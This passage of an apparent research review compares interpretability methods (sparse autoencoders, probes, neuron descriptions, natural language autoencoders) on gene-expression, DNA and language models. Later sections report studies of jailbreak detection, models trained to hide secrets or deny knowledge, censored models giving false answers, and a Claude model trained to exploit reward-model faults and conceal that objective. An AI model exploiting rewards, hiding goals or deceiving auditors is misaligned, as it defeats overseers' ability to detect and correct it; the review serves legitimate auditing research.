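The test may also overlook narrow features. A feature for ten target genes would fire at about ten of the roughly 2,000 gene positions in a cell. If the required effect size is an average over all positions, silencing that feature completely would barely change the average. Kendiukhov compared the knockdown cells with 100,000 control positions. Twenty cells supply about 40,000 positions, but positions from the same cell aren't independent, so the effective sample is much smaller.

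The autoencoder itself may have missed the signal. The K562 dictionary at layer 11 leaves 18% of the variance unexplained, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, used simulated data to document limits on how well autoencoders recover the variables that generated the data. A regulatory signal might also be spread over several features that each change too little to count. Some of Geneformer's features overlap in this way. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found that ablating three related features together had only 59% of the sum of their separate effects.

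A supervised probe would test Kendiukhov's conclusion more directly. Researchers could train it on the full activations to tell a factor's targets from other genes that are equally co-expressed with it, then test it on factors left out of training. Success would show that the dictionary had missed something, and failure would support the conclusion. The study does not report this experiment or the same one on an untrained Geneformer, which would show how much of any success came from the inputs.

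The knocked-down cells' profiles also already contain the effect of the knockdown. If expression of a factor's targets falls, an ordinary co-expression feature for those genes could respond, and the factor would pass even if the model encodes nothing about what controls them. A test of regulatory knowledge would lower only the factor in the profile of an undisturbed cell and check whether the model's predictions for the targets change in the same way as the targets' expression does in the laboratory.

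### Circuits between features

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated 30 well-labelled features at each of several layers and recorded which features changed in later layers. Across four combinations of model, dictionary and cells, this gave 96,892 links between features. In Geneformer, one chain runs from features for DNA damage to features for the checkpoint at which a damaged cell stops dividing, the same order as in real cells.

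In both models, about 53% of the links between labelled features connected features that shared a database term. Kendiukhov considers this far above chance. But the starting features were the ones with the most labels, and some linked pairs share more than 100 terms, so a single shared term is weak evidence of a meaningful link. The percentage also depends on the dictionary. With the mixed-cell dictionaries, it rose to 68.8% when Geneformer processed K562 cells and was 68.5% for other human cells. A researcher who saw only the higher percentages might conclude that Geneformer's knowledge was better organized, although the model was the same throughout.

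Kendiukhov also turned the links into predictions about individual genes and compared them with knockdown data. The predicted direction of change was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs. The chance rate may be higher than the 50% Kendiukhov assumes, because 80% of the links in the main Geneformer experiment were decreases. If 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were decreases, random pairing would agree 56% of the time. For 36 of 599 knocked-down genes, the genes that responded were enriched for predicted targets at an uncorrected 5% level, where chance would give about 30. These results support the finding that the features contain little usable information about regulation, although the predictions rest on lists of each feature's top genes, which already reflect co-expression.

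### Other evidence on regulation

An earlier study of attention in these models, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), reached a similar result. Attention weights from Geneformer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.704, which genes a knockdown would change, and plain correlation between genes scored 0.703. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) Ranking genes by how much their expression varies scored 0.881, without using any information about which gene was knocked down. Adding attention to such simple statistics didn't improve predictions. However, 7 of 18 individual factors did show a reliable signal, and Kendiukhov acknowledges that no decisive positive control shows the method can recover known regulation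 in a realistic setting. The study shares an author and a main source of knockdown data with the feature study, so it isn't an independent replication.

Evidence from the residual stream is more favourable to the models. In *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured how closely transcription factors and their targets align in scGPT. Alignment along three selected directions distinguished true pairs from false ones with an AUROC of 0.602 at the first layer, but the signal faded in later layers and was not significant in the last three. Some of the first-layer signal remained after a correction for co-expression. The analysis covered 195 genes and was part of a search through 183 hypotheses with no overall correction for multiple testing, so this is tentative evidence of a weak signal. In *What Topological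 and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran a similar search in which about 27 of 111 hypotheses passed their main control, but fewer than 15 passed the strictest one.

*Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* reports evidence against a general claim that these models contain no regulatory information. It doesn't directly contradict the layer-11 result in Geneformer, because the study used only the fixed gene vectors from that model's input layer. The study used activations from every layer of scGPT, but Kendiukhov never ran the knockdown test on scGPT's features.

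Kendiukhov suggests that models would need training on perturbation data to learn regulation. In *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) instead added known regulatory relationships and descriptions of cells to the training. Their model did better than earlier models on a range of tasks, despite training on less than 0.5% as many cells. The result suggests that ordinary training leaves out useful information, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the regulatory relationships, because the researchers also added the cell descriptions.

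In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on the incomplete database by simulating cells with 128 genes and a fully known regulatory network. They trained a model on 8,192 cells per perturbation, whereas Kendiukhov's test used 20 per knockdown, and they included versions with random weights as baselines. They traced the model's predictions back to its input genes and found that the conclusions depended strongly on the choice of reference network, baseline and null model. Running Kendiukhov's test on a model known to have learned such a network would show how often the test detects regulatory knowledge when it is present.

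## How features compare with probes, neurons and written explanations

Few features in Geneformer's dictionary matched known gene regulation, but a probe trained on labelled examples might still find that knowledge in the same activations. Researchers who already have a concept in mind can often use a probe instead of a dictionary. They can also examine the model's own neurons, or train another language model to describe an activation in words.

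| Method | What researchers must supply | What they get | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Examples labelled for one concept | A score for that concept | It may rely on an accidental cue or a mixture of concepts |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large sample of activations, then names for the features | Thousands of candidate concepts | It may miss, split or mix concepts |
| Neurons | Descriptions of when each neuron fires | A catalogue of the model's own units | A description may cover only the strongest activations |
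| Natural language autoencoder | A large sample of activations and two more language models | A few paragraphs about one activation | The text may contain invented details |
| Activation oracle | A language model trained to answer questions about activations | An answer to a chosen question | The answer may be a plausible guess |

### Probes trained on features

The encoder computes features from the activation, so any classifier that takes features as input is also a classifier of the activation. With enough labelled examples and a flexible enough method, a classifier trained on features can't be more accurate than one trained on the activation itself.

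Sparse autoencoder features could help a simple probe. Suppose one number y in a medical model is 1 when a patient's potassium is too high, −1 when it is too low and 0 when it is normal. A linear probe on y can't separate abnormal patients from normal ones, because the abnormal values lie on both sides of zero. But two features with the values ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) add up to 1 for every abnormal patient and 0 for every normal one. Features might also help when labels are scarce. An activation has thousands of entries, so many directions will separate 20 examples by chance, whereas the autoencoder may already have a feature for the concept.

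Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested these hopes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They ranked the features by

gapᵢ = |average of fᵢ over positive examples − average of fᵢ over negative examples|

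and trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. The competition was five ordinary methods on the full activation, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with feature probes among the options and once without, and then compared the test scores. This avoided the unfair advantage that features would have gained from trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, feature probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them lowered the average test score slightly. Including them also didn't help on average with as few as two examples, or when positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data. When up to half the training labels were wrong, feature probes had no meaningful advantage over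 logistic regression in a direct comparison.

Features also did worse on eight tasks in which the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. In one, the probe had to recognize sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single feature scored an AUROC of 0.99 in English (guessing scores 0.5) but 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Here too, a feature's failure to fire is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

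An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for features. It took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried this too, and then gave the ordinary probe a better way to use the whole text:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and v is the probe's direction. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are larger at tokens the probe has learned to treat as relevant.

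| What the probes could read | Share of datasets on which features won |
|---|---|
| Last token only, for both | 2.2% |
| Whole text for features, last token for ordinary probes | 19.6% |
| Either, for both | 8.7% |

These percentages are consistent with only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. But a researcher who had stopped at the middle row would have reported a benefit that came mostly from comparing features with a weak baseline. In a forum post about the project, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say that promising results for features repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

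The same caution applies to a 2025 classification study by Gallifant and colleagues. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, its feature-based classifiers beat the baselines on safety-related datasets by using the whole text, reducing each feature to on or off, and keeping every feature in the dictionary. By their account, the study compared these classifiers only with ordinary probes that used a single token.

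One comparison with a probe makes a feature look better than it is. The feature fires on ungrammatical text, and its activations seemed not to match many of the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences where the vote and the label differed, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. But this test favors any method that fits the labels badly. Random guessing would score 50% on those sentences, and a probe that had learned the labels perfectly would score zero. Over all the sentences, the feature and the regression were about equally accurate.

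### Harmful requests and resistance genes

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task on which they expected features to do well. A probe had to detect when a user of Gemma 2 9B wanted something harmful, even if the prompt used a jailbreak (text designed to get around the model's refusals). It also had to ignore harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and disguises. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental cues.

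Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single feature could fit the training data, but about 20 together could. Those features also did well on new examples of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

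Smith and colleagues suggest either that Gemma has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe combines many other concepts, or that Gemma has one that the autoencoder failed to learn. As with the probe for French cities, the probe's success is strong evidence that the information is present but doesn't show which explanation is right.

The features did reveal formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, which the team removed before comparing the methods. The ordinary probes therefore benefited from this correction, although the team thinks it could have found the differences in other ways.

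The results are similar for Evo 2. A 2026 hackathon project on biosecurity screening used simple probes on layer 26 to detect antibiotic-resistance genes in DNA from mixed samples of microbes. A linear probe on the average activation scored an AUROC of 0.888, and a probe that learned which positions to weight scored 0.977. The autoencoder had interpretable features related to resistance, but they were less consistent than the probes. Someone screening for known resistance genes already has labels to train a probe on, which makes a probe the better choice. The gap between the two probes also shows how much a comparison can depend on which probe the features are compared with.

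### Discovering concepts and acting on them

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results come from tasks in which somebody names the concept in advance, such as detecting mentions of dogs, making a model more flattering or removing its knowledge of bioweapons. In another evaluation they discuss, which covered 500 concepts, four simple methods were better than features at detecting the concepts, and prompting and fine-tuning were both better at steering. They find this unsurprising because reconstructions lose information and chat models are trained to follow instructions.

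A dictionary is more useful when the researcher is trying to find out which concept matters. For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on a headline. Even if the answer is a familiar concept such as surprise, a probe can help only if the researcher thinks to test for it. An autoencoder trained on the headlines' embeddings produces a long list of candidate concepts, and a regression can identify which ones predict clicks. Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest using the same method to find unknown predictors of health outcomes, or concepts that bias an existing model.

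Their distinction explains the pattern of results well, but it doesn't establish that features are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues examined several datasets, including one for telling human text from ChatGPT's. A feature that fires mostly on punctuation scored 0.82 on it, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. However, a dictionary can expose several separate cues, while the probe gives only one direction to inspect.

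A feature that predicts clicks on headlines is evidence about readers, because the language model was used only to turn the headlines into numbers. To learn something about the model, a researcher would need to treat the discovered concept as a hypothesis and test it with a probe and then an ablation. A rare concept with no feature would never be tested this way, because it would not be discovered in the first place.

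### Reading neurons directly

Neurons avoid some of the problems with dictionaries because they are part of the model. They don't change when researchers retrain an autoencoder, and they leave no reconstruction error. The usual objection is that most neurons each respond to unrelated things, as in the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023. Goodfire disputed this for modern models in two publications in autumn 2026.

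In the models they studied, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are learned lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and these two ends, or poles, may have different meanings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

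Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools and newer models, and rejects superposition as the main explanation for neurons that seem to mix concepts. In Cammarata's account, many of these neurons began by detecting one pattern and later came to detect related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". People could count this as one function or three, and Cammarata says that such decisions change the percentages. Someone using the neuron as a detector would still need to know about all three patterns.

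Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested three properties in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- **Sparse:** When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.
- **Describable:** They grouped each neuron's strong activations by what causes them and what later neurons do with them. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
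- **Predictable:** Given a description written by AI agents, a judge could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the damage from ablating it, measured against the most that could be restored. The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

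The simulation result is the most informative of these because it connects the description to the model's behaviour. The other figures are easier to achieve than they look. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong equally often on passages that activate it and passages that don't, 95% accuracy would mean about 53 false alarms for every correct detection. Random text also makes the test easy, and distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a harder test of a "Colorado" neuron. As with substitution tests, a small average rise in loss can hide severe damage on a few tokens.

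These figures don't compare neurons with features on the same task, so they support including neurons in such comparisons but don't show that neurons do better. Replying on a forum in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work but asks which texts it used. The commenter suggests testing neurons on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, jailbreaks, and texts that received special emphasis in training. The commenter also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

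### Explanations in plain text

Features and neurons both need labels, and a label describes a unit over many inputs. A natural language autoencoder describes a single activation in text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. A verbalizer V turns the activation x into a text, and a reconstructor R, which sees only the text, tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

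‖x − R(V(x))‖²

This is the same reconstruction error as in a sparse autoencoder, with a written description in place of the feature values. The copies can't do this at first, so the researchers train them on summaries of the text leading up to each token. After this training, the descriptions explain 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, which raises the figure to 60–80%.

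This loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code in which a certain word order stood for something unrelated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

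A bigger problem is that the descriptions make many false claims about the input text, and further training doesn't reduce them. Claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than specific ones. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors are especially a problem when studying what a model knows, because the verbalizer is also a language model and can add its own knowledge. If it decodes "infection" from an activation and adds the name of a likely antibiotic, a reader can't tell from the description which part came from the activation.

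Claims in written explanations are more often true when they recur at neighbouring tokens, and deleting true claims usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Both patterns are too noisy to show whether an individual claim is correct. They also come from claims about the input, which can be checked by reading it, and there is no comparable check for claims about what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations generally agree with features, but both are derived from the same activation, so their agreement is better evidence that the information is present there than that the model uses it.

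Interventions provide some evidence that the model uses the information a written explanation describes. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends a certain couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference. This worked about half the time, mostly producing endings with "mouse" or "house". Like other steering results, this doesn't show how much the model normally relies on that direction.

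### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) compared features, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles with reading the transcript alone. Its pipeline, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

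Gemma-3-27B misread a programming function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. It described the results as staying below "max", although the code adds "min" to them. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one response, so the misleading names were evidently responsible.

Each test item describes such an edit and claims that it changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each of 1,294 claims about Gemma was true. In the comparison conditions, it could also use one tool up to five times. The feature tool returned the 15 most active features, with their descriptions, at up to 32 tokens per call. Two other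 models repeated the test. The table gives AUROC.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With features | With natural language autoencoder | With activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.654 | 0.784 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly worsened Gemini's predictions. Results for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, were also negative. Across different numbers of calls and tokens, Opus's score differed from its transcript-only score by between −0.012 and +0.004. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

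The tools did influence individual answers. When asked for a small model to build a chatbot with, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder didn't mention the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so Opus correctly lowered its estimate that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25. In this case, a concept's absence from the descriptions was useful evidence about what Gemma had not considered.

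In another case, Gemma picked the channel "xqc" on the streaming site Twitch, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity, and wrongly lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32 that changing the default would affect the choice.

Such errors are likely when a tool that shows what is present is used to determine what caused the behaviour. The researchers examined 479 true claims and found that the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal connection for only three. It contained weaker supporting clues more often for true claims than for false ones (47% against 30%), but adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by just 0.001, because the transcript already provided most of the same information.

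The test has limits that matter for domain knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the tools change activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Their results are therefore not evidence against ablation or steering with features. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple and had causes visible in the prompt, so someone reading only the transcript had a good chance of predicting the result. The same kinds of tools have helped with models that researchers had trained to hide something. For ordinary behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive evidence. They note that most of the case studies in Anthropic's safety reports lack a comparison with someone who only reads the transcript.

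The argument that such tools are valuable mainly for suggesting hypotheses also requires a comparison with what a model can guess without them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people writing the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, a discovery made with features or written explanations is more impressive if a model given only a description of the behaviour doesn't suggest it.

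### Changes in research priorities

After their experiments on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept the method for exploring unexplained behaviour and faulty datasets. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems where it can measure practical progress.

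Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. Dictionaries of features were central to that programme. The team now puts more weight on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding its causes. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring activations directly has become more urgent.

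## Using features to find hidden or excluded knowledge

If developers tried to keep a subject out of a model's training data, or trained the model not to discuss it, the model's answers are a poor guide to what it has learned about that subject. Reading features ought to be especially useful in these cases, because an auditor may not know what to ask and may not get a truthful reply. The cases also make good tests of the method, because somebody often knows what was left out or hidden and can check the auditor's findings.

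### Viral DNA in a model trained without viral genomes

Nucleotide Transformer is a family of DNA language models whose developers excluded viral genomes from the training data. *Decode-gLM* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and found features for more than 100 functional annotations. Some of these were for viral regulatory elements, which are stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is, including the CMV enhancer from cytomegalovirus, a common human virus. A second autoencoder, trained on the feature directions of the first, found a more abstract feature related to several HIV annotations.

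The researchers traced the viral signal to contamination in reference databases, the public collections of genomes that supply training data. Such contamination is common. In *Terminating contamination*, Steinegger and Salzberg found 114,035 contaminated sequences in RefSeq and more than 2.1 million in GenBank, two of the largest databases. Some contamination comes from vectors, the carrier DNA that laboratories use to copy and sequence genes. According to *Ten common issues with reference sequence databases and how to mitigate them*, researchers reported in 1992 that vector DNA contaminated 0.23% of GenBank sequences.

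Laboratories often build the CMV enhancer into vectors because it makes cells express a gene strongly, so vectors are a plausible source of this contamination. If they are the source, the model could have learned the enhancer without being trained on the rest of the viral genome, and the feature would be little evidence of what else the model learned about cytomegalovirus.

The feature alone would not have shown that viral DNA was in the model's training data. Like the hypothetical feature for Wikipedia's citation format, it could have come from the autoencoder's own training data. The Oxford team also probed a randomly initialized model and concluded that Nucleotide Transformer had learned the features during its training. Tracing the contamination gives more direct evidence, because anyone can check whether a database entry contains viral DNA.

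Developers can also look for contamination without using features. Steinegger and Salzberg's program searched all of RefSeq in five days on one 32-core machine. Such a search can find foreign DNA that had no noticeable effect on the model, whereas a feature can point to contamination that the model learned from. But the lack of a viral feature wouldn't show that the exclusion had worked, since dictionaries miss many rare concepts. Labels for individual features in these models also need care. *Hidden State Genomics* reports that matching autoencoder features to known regulatory regions gave inconsistent results across the 24 layers of a later Nucleotide Transformer.

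### What Evo 2's activations predict about excluded viruses

The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) out of its training data to reduce the risk of misuse. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, rather than features, to test whether Evo 2's activations still carry information about these viruses. One test was whether the probes could predict laboratory measurements of how mutations affect viral proteins.

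The probe's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.159 with the measurements, similar to the result for a version of ESM-2 whose training data included these viruses. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2's activations contain relevant knowledge even though its training data excluded these viruses. They also stress that the correlation is modest and doesn't show that the model poses a real-world threat.

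The comparison with ESM-2 favours Evo 2, because the probe learned from some of the laboratory measurements and ESM-2 made its predictions without any. A better control was Llama 3.1 8B, a text model that nobody had trained on DNA sequences. The probe on Evo 2 did 52.8% better than the best one on Llama, which puts Llama's correlation at about

0.159 / 1.528 ≈ 0.104

A model with no training on genomes could therefore reach about two thirds of Evo 2's score. The study also used absolute correlations, so a probe that ranked one virus's mutations in exactly the wrong order would have received a perfect score for that virus. The gap between the two models is evidence that training on DNA helped, but the useful knowledge could have come from organisms that Evo 2's developers meant to include in its training data.

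Measuring the effect of excluding viruses requires two models that differ only in whether their training data included them. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such pairs in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, with the ESM-2 design, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation between the model's predictions and measured mutation effects in viruses by 0.124, and left results for other proteins almost unchanged. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

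The filtered models still got better at predicting viral mutations as their size increased. From the smallest size to the largest, their correlation rose by 0.071, compared with 0.196 for the unfiltered models. So roughly a third of the improvement (36%, 95% confidence interval 13–60%) didn't depend on viral training data. Viral proteins are subject to the same chemistry as other proteins, and some are related to proteins found in cells.

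A probe for an excluded virus may succeed because viral sequences leaked into the training data, because the model applies general rules of biology, or because the probe learned most of what it needed from its own labels. Only a leak would mean that the developers failed to remove the data they intended to exclude. *ViroBench* (2026) points to a lack of systematic evaluation of DNA models on viruses, so it is hard to know how often each explanation applies.

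### Models trained to keep a secret

A language model may also use knowledge that it denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to do this so that they could test methods for uncovering the knowledge against a known answer.

| Model family | The secret | How the model uses it | What the auditor must guess |
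|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | It gives hints about the word | The word, in one guess |
| Secret side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | It follows the instruction | The instruction, in five guesses |
| User gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | It gives advice that fits the user | One of two answers |

The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. In each trial it saw one prompt and response, with or without information from inside the secret-keeping model. When that information came from a sparse autoencoder, the researchers ranked the features by

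score = average activation × ln(1 / d)

Here d is the fraction of tokens on which the feature fires in a large sample of text. The logarithm lowers the rank of features that fire on almost everything. For example, a feature with an average activation of 4 that fires on half of all tokens scores 2.8, while one with an average activation of 1 that fires on one token in a thousand scores 6.9. The auditor received either descriptions of the top features or the tokens whose vectors were closest to the feature directions.

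On ordinary prompts, this information raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. But it might not have revealed anything the model was hiding, since any language model that reads a hint about a precious metal could activate a feature for gold. Cywiński and colleagues therefore extracted the same kind of information from the original model, before the secret training. This didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control is good evidence that the useful information came from the secret training.

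Lists of tokens helped the auditor more than written descriptions of features. One source was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from a middle layer to show which tokens that activation makes most likely. Tokens suit these secrets well because "gold" or "female" can appear in the list. A feature description is usually broader, and the auditor has to rely on its accuracy. This result may not carry over to knowledge that no single word expresses, such as how a disease progresses.

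When the auditor asked the model directly for its secret, the best methods were to have the model continue a reply that began with words such as "My secret is", or to have it write the user's next message. These methods needed no access to activations and succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Information from activations also helped in those two settings, but less. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, partly because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for it in another language improved the results.

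Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. The secret then never appears in the activations, so no method for reading them can find it. An auditor who relies on features would do better to ask for something that requires the secret, such as a hint or personal advice, than to ask what the secret is.

The study also corrects a result from an earlier draft, in which the researchers trained the Taboo and user-gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made methods that read activations look unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. Readers could have mistaken this side effect of narrow training for a strength of features. The current version uses ten times as many unrelated examples as examples that convey the secret.

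### Censored models from Chinese developers

Some models withhold knowledge even though no researcher has planted a secret in them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two Qwen3 models from Alibaba that often refuse to answer questions or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include.

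There is strong evidence that the smaller model had learned many of these facts. Over ten attempts at each question, its answers included 26% of them, and this rose to 73% after the researchers trained it to be honest on unrelated subjects. The extra facts must have come from its earlier training, because the honesty data contained nothing about the censored subjects. Simpler methods also worked well, including filling the prompt with earlier truthful answers and having the model continue plain text instead of a chat.

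Casademunt and colleagues found that features added little. They used an autoencoder trained on random text and kept keywords about China out of the examples used to describe its features. Otherwise, a feature could have led them to documents about Tiananmen, and they would have learned what the documents contained rather than what Qwen knew. A few features seemed to provide extra information, but most were closely tied to the tokens that activated them. A feature that fires on "Tiananmen" in a question, like the "Paris" feature in an untrained model, gives the auditor no information beyond the question itself.

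One possible reason is that the model stores facts in its weights, and an autoencoder reads only activations. Qwen might retrieve facts about the protests when it writes a truthful answer, but not when it recites an official position. Comparing features on truthful and false answers to the same question would test this. Casademunt and colleagues didn't find evidence that features help uncover hidden knowledge, but they don't rule out that features could help with future models.

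Probes did better at the narrower task of detecting false answers, which doesn't require supplying the missing facts. The researchers trained them on pairs of identically worded statements unrelated to censorship, with instructions that asked for accurate information in one case and inaccurate information in the other. On the smaller Qwen model, the probes recognized false answers nearly as well as the model itself did when asked to judge them, but they did worse on the larger model. Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true.

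### An audit for a hidden objective

The best-known success in using features for an audit came from Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The goal involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges.

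The researchers invented 52 faults in these reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude on fictional documents describing all 52, then rewarded it for exploiting 47. Claude also began to exploit the other five, along with new faults described in a prompt. It had evidently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Further training taught it to hide this.

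| Team | Access | How it found the invented documents | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Through a feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Through odd behaviour, then features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | Through conversations, then a search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations only | It didn't find them | More than 14 | More than 70 |

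The researcher on team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features fired. One of them also fired on the invented documents in the training data that described the faults. Only about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences the team received were of this kind.

Team 1's 90-minute result is the time of the fastest person in a larger group. Anthropic had planned a single team with autoencoders, but one member in New York solved the problem before most colleagues in California were awake, so the organizers made that person a separate team. Team 3 did not use autoencoders and was still faster than team 2.

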